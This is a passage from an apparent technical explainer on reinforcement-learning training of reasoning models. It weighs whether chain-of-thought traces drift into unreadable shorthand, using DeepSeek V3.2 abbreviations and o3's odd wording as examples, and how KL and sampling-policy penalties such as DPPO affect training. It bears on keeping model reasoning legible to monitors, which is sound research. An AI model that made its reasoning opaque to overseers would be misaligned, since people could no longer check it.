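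One skeptic examined DeepSeek V3.2, which was trained with both a length penalty and a reward for consistent language. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model began in fairly complete sentences, then dropped verbs and spaces and shortened the animals' names. The abbreviations saved no tokens, although they look like a code invented to do so. "Dog" and "Fish" take one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" take two. A 92-token passage of the shorthand took only 89 tokens with the full words restored. The occasional Chinese phrases included a spelling mistake that people make when they type Chinese by sound. The lack of token savings and the spelling mistake both suggest that the model was imitating hurried human notes.

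The example is good evidence against an efficient new language, but weaker evidence against drift. Random drift need not save tokens, and imitated notes can still be hard to follow. The example also does not isolate the effect of the KL penalty, since it includes no matching run at a different $\beta$.

Each side can also explain away much of the other's evidence. A readable trace might reflect undisclosed pressure from the developer, and an unreadable one might come from a training fault. Pressure on a trace also does not always make it easier to read. OpenAI's safety training of o3 put direct pressure on the traces, yet the repetition of odd words seems to have increased.

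The two views imply different results for a run with $\beta=0$, although the argument was not mainly about KL penalties. If drift is the default, meanings should keep shifting as training continues, even when the starting model writes clearly and there is no length penalty. A KL penalty against the original model should slow the shift. If the skeptics are right, a well-built run that starts with clear traces should stay mostly clear. Strange wording should appear mainly when the starting data contain it or the training malfunctions. If it comes from the starting data, a KL penalty would help preserve it.

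The grammar experiment gives each side some support. The model's habits did drift without any reward for the change, but only between two ordinary English constructions. A better test would start several runs from the same model with readable traces, using different random seeds and no length penalty, and have people check at intervals whether familiar words still had their usual meanings.

### Regularization against the sampling policy

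Regularization, which limits how training changes a model, is becoming more common again as models learn to use tools. According to Lambert's lecture, the newer methods focus on a different problem than the original KL penalty did. In large training systems, the copy of the model that produces the samples may be several updates behind the copy that learns from them. The two copies may also run on different software that assigns slightly different probabilities to the same token. These mismatches can make training unstable, especially on long tasks. In TMax, the recipe for terminal agents, there was no instability when tasks took fewer than five turns, but it increased when they took more than ten.

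One remedy, DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization), leaves a token out of the update when the two copies' predictions differ too much at that token. GLM-5 and Kimi were trained with related methods. All of these methods compare the model with the policy that generated the samples, not with the model from the start of training. Like clipping, they can keep each update small while the writing style gradually changes a lot.

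A penalty against the original model can also help with the newer problem. Shah and colleagues trained two Qwen models in a system where samples could lag well behind the current policy. Training was unstable without a KL penalty but stable with $\beta=0.005$, whether they used $K_1$ in the reward or $K_3$ in the loss. They judged these runs by test accuracy and did not compare the wording of the traces.
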